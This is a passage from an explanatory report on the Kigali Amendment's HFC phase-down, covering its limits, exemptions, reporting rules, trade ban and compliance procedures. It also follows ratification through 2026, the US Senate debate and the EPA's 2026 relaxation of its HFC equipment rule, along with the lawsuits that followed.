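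| Fourth limit | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2018) counted 137 members in the main developing group. Members of the European Union may meet their limits jointly if their combined total stays within their combined limit under the treaty.

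Suppose a country in the main developing group consumed HFCs equivalent to an average of 10 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide a year in 2020–2022, and has an HCFC baseline of 8 Mt. Its baseline is:

10 + 0.65 × 8 = 15.2 Mt.

| Years | Share of baseline | Limit (Mt CO2-equivalent) | Compared with use in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 15.2 | 52% more |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 13.7 | 37% more |
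| 2035–2039 | 70% | 10.6 | 6% more |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 7.6 | 24% less |
| 2045 onwards | 20% | 3.0 | 70% less |

The freeze lets this country consume about 50 per cent more than it did in 2020–2022, and its limit stays above that earlier level until 2040. But the limits can restrict consumption much sooner if demand is growing. If consumption rose by 5 per cent a year from 10 Mt in 2021, it would reach 14.8 Mt in 2029, above that year's limit of 13.7 Mt. At 10 per cent a year, it would exceed the freeze level in 2026.

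The final limit is also looser than an 80 per cent cut sounds. If the country used only R-410A in 2020–2022, it bought about 4,790 tonnes of gas a year. In 2045 it could buy about 4,500 tonnes of HFC-32, almost as much by weight, because each tonne counts for about a third as much. It could buy far more of a gas with a lower warming potential, and unlimited amounts of a gas that isn't listed.

Most of the room in the early years comes from the HCFC component. Developing countries could still consume 65 per cent of their HCFC baselines from 2020, and the formula adds the same percentage, so it leaves room to replace all of those HCFCs with HFCs that cause as much warming. India's group also adds 65 per cent, but its baseline years are 2024–2026, and from 2025 developing countries may consume only 32.5 per cent of their HCFC baselines. By then many of the replacements will already appear in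 the group's HFC figures, so some demand may count towards its baseline twice.

Developed countries face much tighter limits. With the same 10 Mt of HFCs and 8 Mt of HCFCs, a developed country in the main group would have a baseline of 11.2 Mt. Its first limit, in 2019, would be 10.1 Mt, about what it used in 2011–2013. In 2024 the limit would drop to 6.7 Mt.

India's group also has more generous percentages. Between 2028 and 2050 its members may consume a total of 16.6 times their annual baseline, against 13.6 times for the main developing group. In return they face the steepest single step in the treaty, from 70 per cent of baseline in 2046 to 15 per cent in 2047. A government that waited until the deadline would have to cut consumption by almost four-fifths in one year. The parties must decide whether to delay the group's freeze by two years after TEAP's technology review, due four or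 five years before 2028. The decision that provides for this possible delay does not define how much growth would justify it.

A country can also raise its later limits by consuming more in its baseline years. In the example, an extra 3 Mt in 2022 would raise the three-year average by 1 Mt and allow the country to consume another 17.6 Mt between 2024 and 2050. The parties did limit the incentive to build factories so that the Multilateral Fund would later pay to convert them. The Fund will not pay for capacity installed after 1 January 2020 in the main developing group, or after 1 January 2024 in India's group.

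### The exemption for very hot countries

The exemption for hot climates lets a country keep buying HFCs for certain air conditioners without counting that gas against its limits. The decision names 34 eligible countries, mostly in Africa and the Middle East. They include every member of India's group except India. Although parts of India are extremely hot, it is probably missing because the test uses temperatures averaged over a country's whole territory.

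Only three kinds of equipment qualify: systems in which one outdoor unit serves several indoor ones, split systems that blow air through ducts, and ducted packaged units for commercial buildings. The common household air conditioner, with one outdoor unit connected to one wall unit, does not qualify, and neither do refrigerators or car air conditioners. TEAP and outside experts on hot climates must reassess the list every four years, counting from the freeze, and can recommend adding or removing equipment.

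To use the exemption, a government must notify the Secretariat at least a year before its freeze, so the nine eligible countries in India's group have until 1 January 2027. The government must then report the exempt gas separately, which lets the other parties see how heavily it relies on the exemption.

The parties also anticipated that a hot country waiting for a good substitute might keep using HCFC-22 in these machines and exceed its limit under the HCFC phase-out. For 2025 and 2026, they agreed to postpone any compliance review of such a country if it asked them to and kept to the HCFC schedule in its other industries. They were to consider by 2026 whether to extend the postponement by two years. The parties can also exempt other essential uses, as the treaty has long done for ozone-depleting gases, and will consider in 2029 how to grant these exemptions.

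### Licences and reports

Each party must license imports and exports of HFCs, because a limit on imports is useful only if the government knows what enters the country. Parties had to start licensing by 1 January 2019 or within three months of the amendment taking effect for them, whichever was later. Developing countries that were not ready could wait until 1 January 2021. An importer needs a licence before bringing in HFCs, so the authorities can stop issuing licences when the country reaches its limit, and customs officers can seize unlicensed shipments. The amendment does not tell governments how to divide the national limit among companies.

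Licensing covers used, recycled and reclaimed gas as well as new gas. Reclaimed gas is used gas that a specialist plant has restored to the quality of new gas. Recycled gas does not count towards consumption, so without this rule a trader could evade the limit by labelling new gas as recycled.

Every party also sends the Ozone Secretariat annual figures for its production, imports and exports, within nine months of the end of the year. The Secretariat uses them to calculate the party's consumption and compares it with the party's limit. It has no inspectors and relies on what governments report. Trade offers a partial check, since one country's exports should appear as another's imports, but production for the home market has no second record. If one country reports exporting 500 tonnes to another that reports receiving 300, someone has made a mistake or diverted the gas.

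The ozone treaty requires governments to report emissions of only one gas, HFC-23. They do not have to report leaks from refrigerators or air conditioners.

### The duty to destroy HFC-23

From 1 January 2020, a party that makes HCFCs or HFCs must ensure that its factories destroy their HFC-23 emissions "to the extent practicable", within the same year and with technology the parties have approved. Article 5 lets developing countries delay the cuts in consumption and production but not this duty, so it began for China and India years before any reduction in their use of HFCs. A state that ratifies later takes on the duty when the amendment takes effect for it.

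The qualification "to the extent practicable" replaced a numerical limit on HFC-23 emissions. The negotiating group's draft of 14 October, UNEP's *Further Amendment of the Montreal Protocol* (2016), would have capped them at 0.1 per cent of the mass of HCFCs or HFCs made on each production line. In the final session, Belarus doubted that anyone could measure emissions so precisely. Switzerland suggested allowing no emissions from the pipes that vent waste gas, but Saudi Arabia objected that this would be costly for manufacturers. Delegates agreed instead to require the gas to be destroyed, and the United States supplied the qualification. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports both the new wording and the 0.1 per cent cap as outcomes of the meeting, but the cap is not in the adopted treaty.

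The difference between the draft and the adopted text could be large. The factory in the earlier example makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and, with it, 300 tonnes of HFC-23. The draft's cap would have let it release 10 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, equivalent to 148,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so it would have had to keep about 97 per cent of the gas out of the air. If its incinerator failed for a month and the factory kept running, it would vent 25 tonnes, equivalent to 370,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would clearly have breached the draft, but whether it breaches the adopted text depends on whether the company could practicably have stored the gas or stopped production, and the treaty does not define "practicable".

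The reporting rule is more exact, requiring governments to give annual HFC-23 emissions for each factory, including equipment leaks, vent releases and whatever escapes from the destruction unit. The figure excludes gas the factory has captured for use, storage or destruction. Anyone who knows a factory's output can estimate how much HFC-23 it should have produced, compare that with the reported emissions and ask what happened to the rest.

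Some governments doubted that they could afford to meet the obligation. According to UNEP, one delegate told the meeting that her country could not comply without financial help.

### The trade ban that starts in 2033

From 1 January 2033, parties may not import HFCs from non-parties or export HFCs to them. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a fact sheet for developing countries, counts members of the Montreal Protocol that have not ratified the amendment as non-parties. The treaty's existing restrictions on exporting technology to non-parties will cover HFCs from the same date. Under the amendment, these rules could not take effect until at least seventy states had ratified it. Far more have done so, and the United Nations' *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal*, the French version of its official record, now gives the date without conditions.

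Unlike the trade rules for CFCs, the 2033 ban does not cover products that contain the gas. A country outside the agreement could still export air conditioners filled with R-410A if it could get the gas. The ban would most hurt a non-party that imports its refrigerant, because it could buy only from other non-parties. A non-party with its own chemical plants would lose its foreign customers for the gas but could still sell air conditioners abroad.

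The treaty's exemption for non-parties that comply fully and report their data still applies, and the Kigali Amendment adds the HFC limits to the controls such a state must meet. In 2033 a developed country would have to hold its consumption to 30 per cent of its baseline, as if it had joined. Even then, parties would be permitted but not required to allow the trade, under the original clause as printed in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt (1989).

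The draft of 14 October had the trade rules take effect in 2029, with a further year for parties to impose the bans, but the starting date moved to 2033 during the last night. China had asked for a delay of five years from the date when the HFC controls applied to developing countries, and India added that nobody needed the extra year. The main developing group's freeze was set for 2024 and that of India's group for 2028, so adding five years gives 2029 or 2033. The parties apparently chose the later group as the reference point, so no developing country would face the ban until its own limits had been in force for five years.

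In 2016 the penalty was more than sixteen years away, which may have weakened its influence on governments. A finance ministry that discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year would treat a loss of $100 million in 2033 as if it were $46 million in 2016, or $22 million at 10 per cent. A minister who expected to be in office for four or five years might have ignored the penalty altogether.

A government can also delay ratifying without facing the ban. The amendment takes effect for a new party on the ninetieth day after it ratifies, so a state that ratified by 3 October 2032 would avoid the ban entirely. It would still have to meet that year's limit, because the schedules follow the calendar regardless of when a state ratifies. For a developed country that had made no preparations, that would mean an abrupt cut to 30 per cent of baseline. The developing country in the earlier example could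 still consume 13.7 Mt, well above its use in 2020–2022. The ban therefore gives developed countries some reason to begin early, but gives most developing countries very little.

The ban on trade with non-parties from 2033 may have more influence on companies. A chemical plant that opened in 2020 could still be running in 2033, so investors would hesitate to build an export plant in a country that might remain outside the amendment. Even before 2033, a party's HFC exports to non-parties may count against its own limit, because the 1993 rule against subtracting such exports from consumption, read literally, now applies to HFCs.

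The treaty has delayed trade bans before. Its ban on exporting HCFCs to non-parties started only in 2004, according to UNEP's current text of Article 4, about eleven years after the parties first agreed to control those gases. China is unlikely to have raised the date if its government thought the ban meaningless.

In Barrett's model, a trade ban works only once most countries have joined. By 2033 a state that had not joined would probably be one of very few, and almost all suppliers and customers would be in countries that had, so the ban could matter a great deal to it. But the ban is a poor explanation for a decision to ratify in 2017 or 2018.

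### How the parties deal with breaches

When a party's figures show that it has exceeded a limit, the Secretariat first asks for an explanation. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, a body of ten parties that serve two-year terms. A party can also complain about another party, or report that it cannot meet its own obligations. The committee can only make recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which decides what to do.

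The usual remedy is a plan of action, in which the country commits to yearly targets that bring it back within its limit. The Kigali meeting dealt with one such case, Guatemala, which had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2013 and 2014 but was back within them by 2015. The parties told it to finish its plan and agreed to treat it like any party in good standing, and to continue its financial help, as long as it kept working towards its targets.

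Israel had not reported some of its uses of controlled substances in 2014 and 2015, or explained how it would keep a stockpile of surplus bromochloromethane, an ozone-depleting chemical, from unauthorised buyers. It had also not answered repeated requests from the committee. The parties expressed concern and set a deadline of 31 March 2017, but imposed no penalty. Such cases were so rare that the committee's president spoke of a "light agenda".

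The parties have stronger measures. The list they adopted in 1992 runs from assistance to formal cautions to suspending a party's rights and privileges under the treaty, including those concerning trade and the Multilateral Fund. A party that lost its trading rights would be in much the same position as a non-party, and the other parties hinted at this threat when Russia fell behind in the 1990s.

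For HFCs this threat is weak until 2033, because parties may trade HFCs with non-parties until then. A developing country could lose money from the Fund before then, but developed countries receive no money from it. If a developed country broke its HFC limits in 2027, for example, the other parties could criticise it, caution it, or try to suspend privileges that concern other gases. Suspending those privileges would be a severe response to a breach over HFCs alone.

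The procedure also depends on governments reporting their own breaches, or at least figures that reveal them, so it works well when a country openly misses a target but badly when factories there produce gas in secret. EIA (2025), a briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency, asks whether the treaty's institutions are fit to handle HFCs. It cites a paper that the Secretariat wrote in 2019, after unexpected emissions of CFC-11, about illegal production and trade and possible gaps in the non-compliance procedure.

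### How a party can leave

Under Article 19 of the Protocol, a party may withdraw by written notice to the UN Secretary-General once four years have passed since it took on the first CFC controls. For almost every state, that period ended long ago. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice arrives, or later if the state chooses.

The Kigali Amendment has no withdrawal clause of its own, and the Protocol provides no procedure for leaving a single amendment. A party that objected only to the HFC limits would apparently have to leave the whole treaty. It would become a non-party for every controlled gas and face the older trade bans as soon as its withdrawal took effect. It would also lose its vote on future changes and, if a developing country, its access to the Fund. A state that had never ratified the amendment would face only the ban on HFC trade, and not before 2033.

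## Ratification from 2017 to 2026, and the case of the United States

### The order in which states joined

The Kigali Amendment needed twenty ratifications to enter into force on 1 January 2019, and Sweden became the twentieth party to ratify it on 17 November 2017. The number of ratifications passed seventy, the minimum for the trade ban, in the spring of 2019. By November 2026 it had reached 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from Kigali.

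| Year | New parties | Running total | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 23 | Rwanda, Canada, Germany, United Kingdom |
| 2018 | 42 | 65 | European Union, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria |
| 2019 | 26 | 91 | Argentina, South Africa, Vietnam |
| 2020 | 21 | 112 | Russia, Malaysia, Bangladesh |
| 2021 | 17 | 129 | China, India, Turkey |
| 2022 | 17 | 146 | United States, Brazil, Indonesia |
| 2023 | 9 | 155 | South Korea, Egypt, Spain |
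| 2024 | 8 | 163 | Kuwait, United Arab Emirates, Thailand |
| 2025 | 9 | 172 | Saudi Arabia, Pakistan |
| 2026, to November | 4 | 176 | Haiti, Madagascar, Israel |

Almost two-thirds of these parties had joined by the end of 2020, more than twelve years before the trade ban and three years before any developing country had to freeze its HFCs. China accepted the amendment on 17 June 2021 and India ratified it on 27 September.

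Most of the ten countries on the latest schedule joined late. India was the first, followed by Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates in 2024, when the group's baseline years began, and by Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in 2025. The group's freeze does not start until 2028. These governments seem to have ratified as their own obligations came closer. Fear of the trade ban would not explain that timing, because a state could avoid the ban by joining as late as October 2032.

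Twenty-two parties still have not ratified the amendment. Five are in Africa (Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan), five in the Middle East (Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Yemen and the State of Palestine), five elsewhere in Asia (Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Timor-Leste), five in the Americas (Jamaica, Dominica, Antigua and Barbuda, Suriname and Guyana) and two in Europe (Ukraine and Monaco). None is a major producer of HFCs.

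Governments seldom say why they have not ratified a treaty, so the reasons are mostly guesswork. Several of these countries are at war or recently were. Others are very small and have few officials to draft the necessary laws. Iran, Iraq and Qatar belong to the group whose limits start in 2028, so they have had little reason to hurry. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are harder to explain. They insisted on an easier schedule in Kigali and got it, but its first two cuts have taken effect and they still have not ratified. If they joined now, they would immediately have to keep their consumption to 65 per cent of baseline, and to 30 per cent from 2029.

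### An American law before the treaty

The United States took six years to ratify an amendment that its own diplomats had championed. The US constitution requires the president to submit a treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must approve it. Donald Trump became president three months after the Kigali meeting. A group of Republican senators asked him to submit the amendment, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

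Those senators mainly made a trade argument. They warned in a letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Trump drags feet on climate treaty and Republicans aren't happy* (2019), that staying out of the amendment could transfer an American advantage to China, which they accused of dumping outdated products on the American market. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where companies make the newer refrigerants, repeatedly asked the White House and the EPA for updates and was told only that they were studying the matter. Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, told Roll Call that people in a position to know blamed the EPA for the delay and said the State Department was ready to proceed.

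Kennedy and Carper meanwhile pursued the same cuts through an ordinary law that needed no treaty. Their American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act had 16 Republican and 16 Democratic backers in the Senate, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Carper and Kennedy Introduce Amendment to Phase Down Use of HFCs*. The committee's Republican chairman, John Barrasso of Wyoming, joined a compromise in September 2020. Congress put the act into a large spending bill, which Trump signed on 27 December 2020.

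The act requires the EPA to cut American production and consumption of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. A company needs allowances to make or import the gases, and the EPA issues fewer of them as the limit falls. Companies may trade allowances. The EPA has said that the act covers nearly the same gases as the Kigali Amendment and follows the same schedule.

By the time senators considered the treaty, American companies already had to make the cuts, and would have had to continue even if the treaty failed. Congress had made the harder decision in 2020, when it imposed binding limits on an American industry. The trade ban was still twelve years off, and most of the affected manufacturers were asking for the law.

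### The promised jobs and exports

Supporters relied heavily on industry forecasts. In the Congressional Record's *Amendment to Montreal Protocol ("Kigali Amendment")* (2022), Robert Menendez, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, cited estimates of 33,000 manufacturing jobs, $4.8 billion a year in extra exports and $12.5 billion a year in extra output. Carper spoke of 150,000 jobs by 2027 and cited a 2018 University of Maryland study that put the economic benefits at nearly $40 billion by the same year. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Kigali Ratification a Win for Manufacturers* also gave the $12.5 billion figure, but described it as new investment.

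These numbers are weak evidence of what the treaty itself would add. On the first day of debate Carper credited ratification with the 150,000 jobs, and on the second he credited the $40 billion to the AIM Act "paired with ratification". The act had already obliged companies to redesign their products, so the Senate's vote affected only the gains in foreign markets, not any jobs from the redesign work. The forecasts also stop at 2027, six years before the trade ban begins, so they cannot measure what the ban would have cost American exporters.

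Still, the forecasts had industry support. The industries that made or used fluorocarbons employed about 593,000 people and had factories in many states, including Republican ones. Refindustry's *AHRI, Alliance Seek Senate Support for Kigali Amendment* (2022) reported on a letter to Senate leaders from two trade groups. One, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, had accepted international controls on CFCs in 1986 under an earlier name. The other, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), represents 320 manufacturers and had wanted a worldwide phase-down for more than a decade.

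### What senators argued in September 2022

Joe Biden sent the amendment to the Senate in November 2021, and the Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. It needed two-thirds of the 96 senators voting, or 64. All 48 Democrats and independents present voted for it, so it needed at least 16 Republicans and got 21. The same 21 had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act in August, a much larger climate and tax law that passed only when the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* attributes the difference to business, because the amendment does not regulate fossil fuels and companies saw no disadvantage in it.

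The table compares the main speeches on the amendment during the two days of debate.

| Senator | Vote | 2033 trade ban | Exports and jobs | China | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menendez (Democrat) | For | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carper (Democrat) | For | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only that HFCs are "bad for our environment" |
| Lee (Republican) | Against | No | No | Yes | Called the effect of HFCs very small |
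| Sullivan (Republican) | Against | No | No | Yes | Only that giving China more time harms the environment |

Menendez opened by saying the treaty was about American competitiveness, security and "challenging China". He did not mention warming in either of his speeches. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, did say before the vote that the amendment could reduce global temperatures by about half a degree Celsius by the end of the century. But climate became far more prominent after the vote. Schumer then called the amendment and the Inflation Reduction Act the "strongest one-two punch against climate change" by any Congress (Congressional Record, 2022). Carper, who had spent two days talking about jobs, spoke of keeping the planet going for children and grandchildren. The next day Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, called the amendment the most significant climate treaty in thirty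 years.

The contrast suggests that Democrats chose the arguments most likely to win Republicans, so the speeches are weak evidence of Democrats' own motives and better evidence of what Republicans would accept. Marco Rubio of Florida explained his vote by saying that ratification would open export markets without changing American law, in a statement reproduced in AmericanTowns' *Rubio Backs Kigali Amendment, Touts Benefit to American Manufacturers*. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana praised his state's workers and companies and said that China should be held to the same standards, according to his office's *Cassidy Votes in Support of Next Generation Coolant Manufacturers* (2022). Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia supported ratification because Congress had already passed the law needed to carry it out, as she explained in the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022).

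The trade ban was part of the argument for ratification. Menendez told senators that from 2033 the amendment's members, then 137, would have to block most HFCs from countries outside it. Carper warned that American companies could lose full access to refrigerant markets, and Kennedy's office made a similar point in *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*. These arguments are the clearest sign that the ban influenced a major government.

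But the senators overstated the threat. Menendez said companies would be unable to sell products they had led the world in developing. The ban does not cover finished air conditioners or HFOs, so it would have applied only to ordinary HFCs and the many new blends that mix an HFC with an HFO. The United States might also have qualified for the exemption for countries that comply without joining, because the AIM Act already kept American consumption on the treaty's schedule. Menendez and Carper did not mention this exemption. But the other parties would have had to approve it, so ratifying was the safer way to protect exports.

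Opponents talked mostly about China. Barrasso, who had helped pass the AIM Act, now said that the treaty put the United States at a "competitive disadvantage to China for 10 additional years", as Wolfson (2022) reported in *Barrasso Scores Victory With Amendment That Prevents China From Receiving Preferential Status*. Mike Lee of Utah objected that American taxpayers would subsidise Chinese companies through the Multilateral Fund. He also cited an EPA estimate that HFCs add only 0.05°C to projected warming, a tenth of Schumer's figure. Schumer was comparing full worldwide compliance with unchecked growth until 2100. Lee did not say what his number covered, so the two may not measure the same thing. Outside the Senate, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Statement on the Passage of the Kigali Amendment* (2022) called the treaty a consumer tax on air conditioning and a surrender of sovereignty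 to the United Nations. (Americans for Prosperity is a conservative campaign group.)

Before the main vote, the Senate agreed by 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country. It also required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the treaty's list of developing countries before the parties' thirty-fifth meeting. The Senate could only order a proposal, which the other parties would have had to accept, and China keeps its later deadlines. The headline on Wolfson's article, which describes this as preventing China's preferential status, overstates the effect. As Menendez pointed out, American membership had no bearing on how the treaty classified China. The declaration's two sponsors, Lee and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, still voted against the treaty. The declaration may have made it easier for other Republicans to vote yes by letting them put the same complaint on record.

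Few senators appear to have found the treaty very controversial. The Senate spent much of the time set aside for it on speeches about Iran, migration, fentanyl and inflation. The United States deposited its ratification on 31 October 2022, and the amendment took effect for it ninety days later.

### National quota and equipment rules

American companies face two controls on HFCs, and only one of them has changed. The quota limits the total amount that companies may make or import, but does not restrict who may use it. A second part of the AIM Act lets the EPA restrict high-warming HFCs in particular kinds of new equipment. The agency used this power in October 2023 to issue its Technology Transitions Rule, which covered refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and aerosols.

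Both are useful because a quota alone lets each buyer put off switching. A supermarket might install a cheap HFC system and assume that it could outbid others for gas later. If enough supermarkets did this, the shrinking quota could not meet their demand for top-up gas. An equipment rule prevents this by setting a date after which new systems must use something else. Manufacturers can also expect customers for the new products by that date.

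On 21 May 2026 Trump announced a relaxation of the equipment rule at the White House, with supermarket executives beside him. The EPA published the final text on 26 May. It sets later compliance dates and looser interim limits on global warming potential, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). Under the old rule, any new systems that supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses bought had to be free of high-warming HFCs, with deadlines in 2026 and 2027. They could keep using and repairing the systems they already had. The new rule gives them five or six more years, as Chemnick (2026) explains in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*.

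The EPA estimated that the change would save $976 million by 2050, or roughly $40 million a year. According to Chemnick, the agency fully counted only the lower purchase price of HFC systems. It did not quantify the losses of manufacturers that had prepared for the original dates.

| | What it controls | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the Kigali Amendment | National production and consumption | In force |
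| Quota under the AIM Act | Gas that companies make or import | Not changed by the May 2026 rule |
| Equipment rules under the AIM Act | Gases allowed in new equipment | Relaxed in May 2026, with lawsuits pending |

The United States remained in the treaty after the May rule. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026) counted it among the ratifying countries in October, and it does not appear among the 22 parties that were still outside the amendment in November. Delaying the equipment restrictions does not breach the amendment, because the amendment does not require them. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a case against the EPA's use of its powers under the AIM Act, which left in place a ruling in the agency's favour (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

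The delay is awkward because the quota keeps shrinking. Under the common schedule, the American limit falls from 60 to 30 per cent of baseline in 2029 and to 15 per cent in 2036. Suppose a supermarket installs an HFC system with a one-tonne charge in 2031, and the system leaks 25 per cent a year, so the owner needs 250 kilograms of new gas annually. By 2036 the national supply, in CO2-equivalent, will be a quarter of what it was in 2026, and the system may have ten or more years left to run. Refills could cost the owner more than the system saved on purchase, and homeowners and other businesses would also pay more for the HFCs they need.

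The treaty does not count HFCs sealed inside imported freezers toward a country's limit, so a later equipment deadline could let more HFCs enter the United States uncounted.

### Who went to court

The rule produced five sets of legal challenges in two months, all in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

| Filed in 2026 | Challengers | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| June | AHRI and the Alliance, for manufacturers | The delay leaves companies with costs they cannot recover |
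| June | Three associations of distributors and contractors | Demand for HFCs will rise while the law cuts supply |
| 20 July | Natural Resources Defense Council | The EPA's analysis of costs was faulty |
| 21 July | Eighteen states, the District of Columbia and New York City | The rule is arbitrary and violates the AIM Act |
| 24 July | Alta Refrigeration and a trade association | The relief for cold-storage warehouses is too small |

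The distributors and contractors made the supply argument most directly. The plumbing and cooling contractors' association PHCC and its two partners said in a joint announcement that the rule threatened to destabilise the refrigerant market (PHCC, 2026). The states added that shops might pass higher prices on to customers, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

Alta, a Georgia company that builds and installs industrial refrigeration systems, is the exception. Vice-President JD Vance and the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, visited it in August 2025 to promote their plans for refrigerants. McKenna (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* that Alta now argues the EPA did not go far enough. Its suit concerns only the part of the rule on cold-storage warehouses, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration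 Distributors International v. EPA*.

On 18 August the two manufacturers' groups asked the court to speed up their case. Their timetable would allow arguments by December and a ruling as early as 2027 (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). One of their claims was that the AIM Act did not allow the rule to take effect only sixty days after publication, and they feared this claim would become moot before the judges reached it. Unless the court suspends the rule, supermarkets can use the later deadlines while the case is pending, so manufacturers could win and still lose a year or more of sales.

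### Do firms defend the limits they have prepared for?

Many companies had already invested to meet the original deadlines. HillPhoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration systems for supermarkets, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for them. Lennox told the EPA that it had millions of dollars tied up in raw materials and expected customers to cancel orders if the deadline moved. John Hurst, the Alliance's director and a former Lennox executive, said the government was rewarding companies that had not invested and "punishing those companies that did invest". He expected foreign manufacturers to keep selling their older equipment in the United States.

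Suppose such a company spends $20 million converting a factory and expects to earn $4 million a year from the new line, enough to recover its money in five years. If the government postpones the deadline by five years and half the customers keep buying old equipment, the company recovers only $10 million in its first five years. A competitor that never converted has spent nothing and keeps its customers. The first company would have been better off if the government had never set the deadline, so once it has spent the money, it has a strong reason to oppose a delay.

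The companies were defending the timetable more than strict limits. After the EPA issued the equipment rule in 2023, AHRI, the Alliance and the main distributors' association all petitioned for changes to it, according to EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration of the Technology Transitions 2023 Final Rule*. Chemours, the refrigerant maker that DuPont spun off in 2015, challenged the rule in court. In 2026 the distributors and contractors supported relaxing parts of the rule, including ending bans on installing certain equipment, according to Contracting Business' *HVACR Industry Associations Challenge EPA Technology Transition Rule*. Solstice Advanced Materials, which makes substitutes for HFCs, told the EPA it could accept shorter extensions. Firms like these wanted changes that suited their products and stock, but opposed a delay long enough to strand their investments.

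Supermarkets wanted something different from what the manufacturers wanted, because supermarkets earn nothing from selling new refrigerants and have to pay for the new equipment. Food retailers had also challenged the 2023 rule in court, and the administration presented the delay as a way to lower food prices. The manufacturers had faced little organised opposition from other businesses in 2020 and 2022, but in 2026 they faced a large industry with a popular argument about the cost of groceries, and they lost, at least for now.

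The manufacturers' earlier success, the AIM Act, has proved more durable. The EPA could postpone the equipment deadlines by issuing a new rule, but it cannot cancel the 85 per cent cut in HFCs, because Congress wrote that into the act. The manufacturers and their allies can now ask judges to enforce the act against the agency. They could not have done this with the treaty alone, because the Senate declared that the Kigali Amendment has no direct force in American law.

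## Cuts, money and substitutes, 2019 to 2026

### Reported production and consumption

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note of October 2026. Every developed country except one had met its first two targets, a 10 per cent cut by 2019 and a 40 per cent cut by 2024, according to a July draft of the note. A few developing countries found errors in their early data and asked to have their baselines revised.

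The first limit was easy for most developing countries to meet, because the HCFC component lifts the freeze well above their 2020–2022 consumption. Their consumption began to fall in 2023, a year before the freeze, even though the freeze did not require a fall. The draft note called this "a significant achievement".

Stockpiling could also explain the timing. Developing countries' consumption peaked in 2022, the last of the three years that set their baselines. If importers bought extra gas that year and stored it, they would have raised their country's later limits. Its recorded consumption would then have dropped in 2023 as they sold the stock, even if nobody used less gas.

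But there are other reasons to expect a fall. HFC-32, which uses up much less of a country's limit than R-410A, has taken a large share of the market for new room air conditioners in China and India. The pandemic also held down consumption in some countries in 2020 and 2021, enough that the parties took a special decision on those countries' baselines in 2023. If stockpiles explain most of the fall, purchases should recover once companies have used them up, so the data for 2025 and 2026 will be better evidence of the cause than the peak is.

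The world total peaked a year later than the developing countries' total, so developed countries must have reported more in 2023 than in 2022. Companies there had a reason to buy early because the limit was about to drop from 90 to 60 per cent of baseline. Some of the rise may also come from a change in which countries reported, since the totals include only parties that report and the amendment took effect for the United States in January 2023.

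In Europe, the amendment has so far required less than domestic law. The European Union had cut its HFC consumption by 72 per cent by 2024, when the amendment required a 40 per cent cut. The EU's first law on fluorinated gases dates from 2006 and Japan's from 2001, and Australia and Canada also acted early. Most developing countries had no such laws, and the licensing and quota systems they are now setting up are a more direct result of the amendment. The amendment's contribution is therefore probably still small, but it should grow as developing countries' limits tighten.

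Emissions will fall later than consumption. By one estimate quoted in the draft note, the world's equipment and foam held CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs equivalent to 13.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022. The HFC part of this stock is expected to keep growing until about 2030.

The parties have also become a little tougher on breaches. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had taken such a step, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). North Korea is a small market with few allies, so the other parties lost little by the decision. But it shows that they will impose the trade penalty on a member, which they only hinted at with Russia in the 1990s.

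### How much warming the amendment avoids

Supporters usually say that the amendment will avoid "up to 0.5°C" of warming by 2100. The Secretariat's note gives the same figure, and adds that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C by mid-century and more than 80 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent by 2050. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, as quoted by its publisher, IISD, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C, so the figure supporters usually cite is the top of that range.

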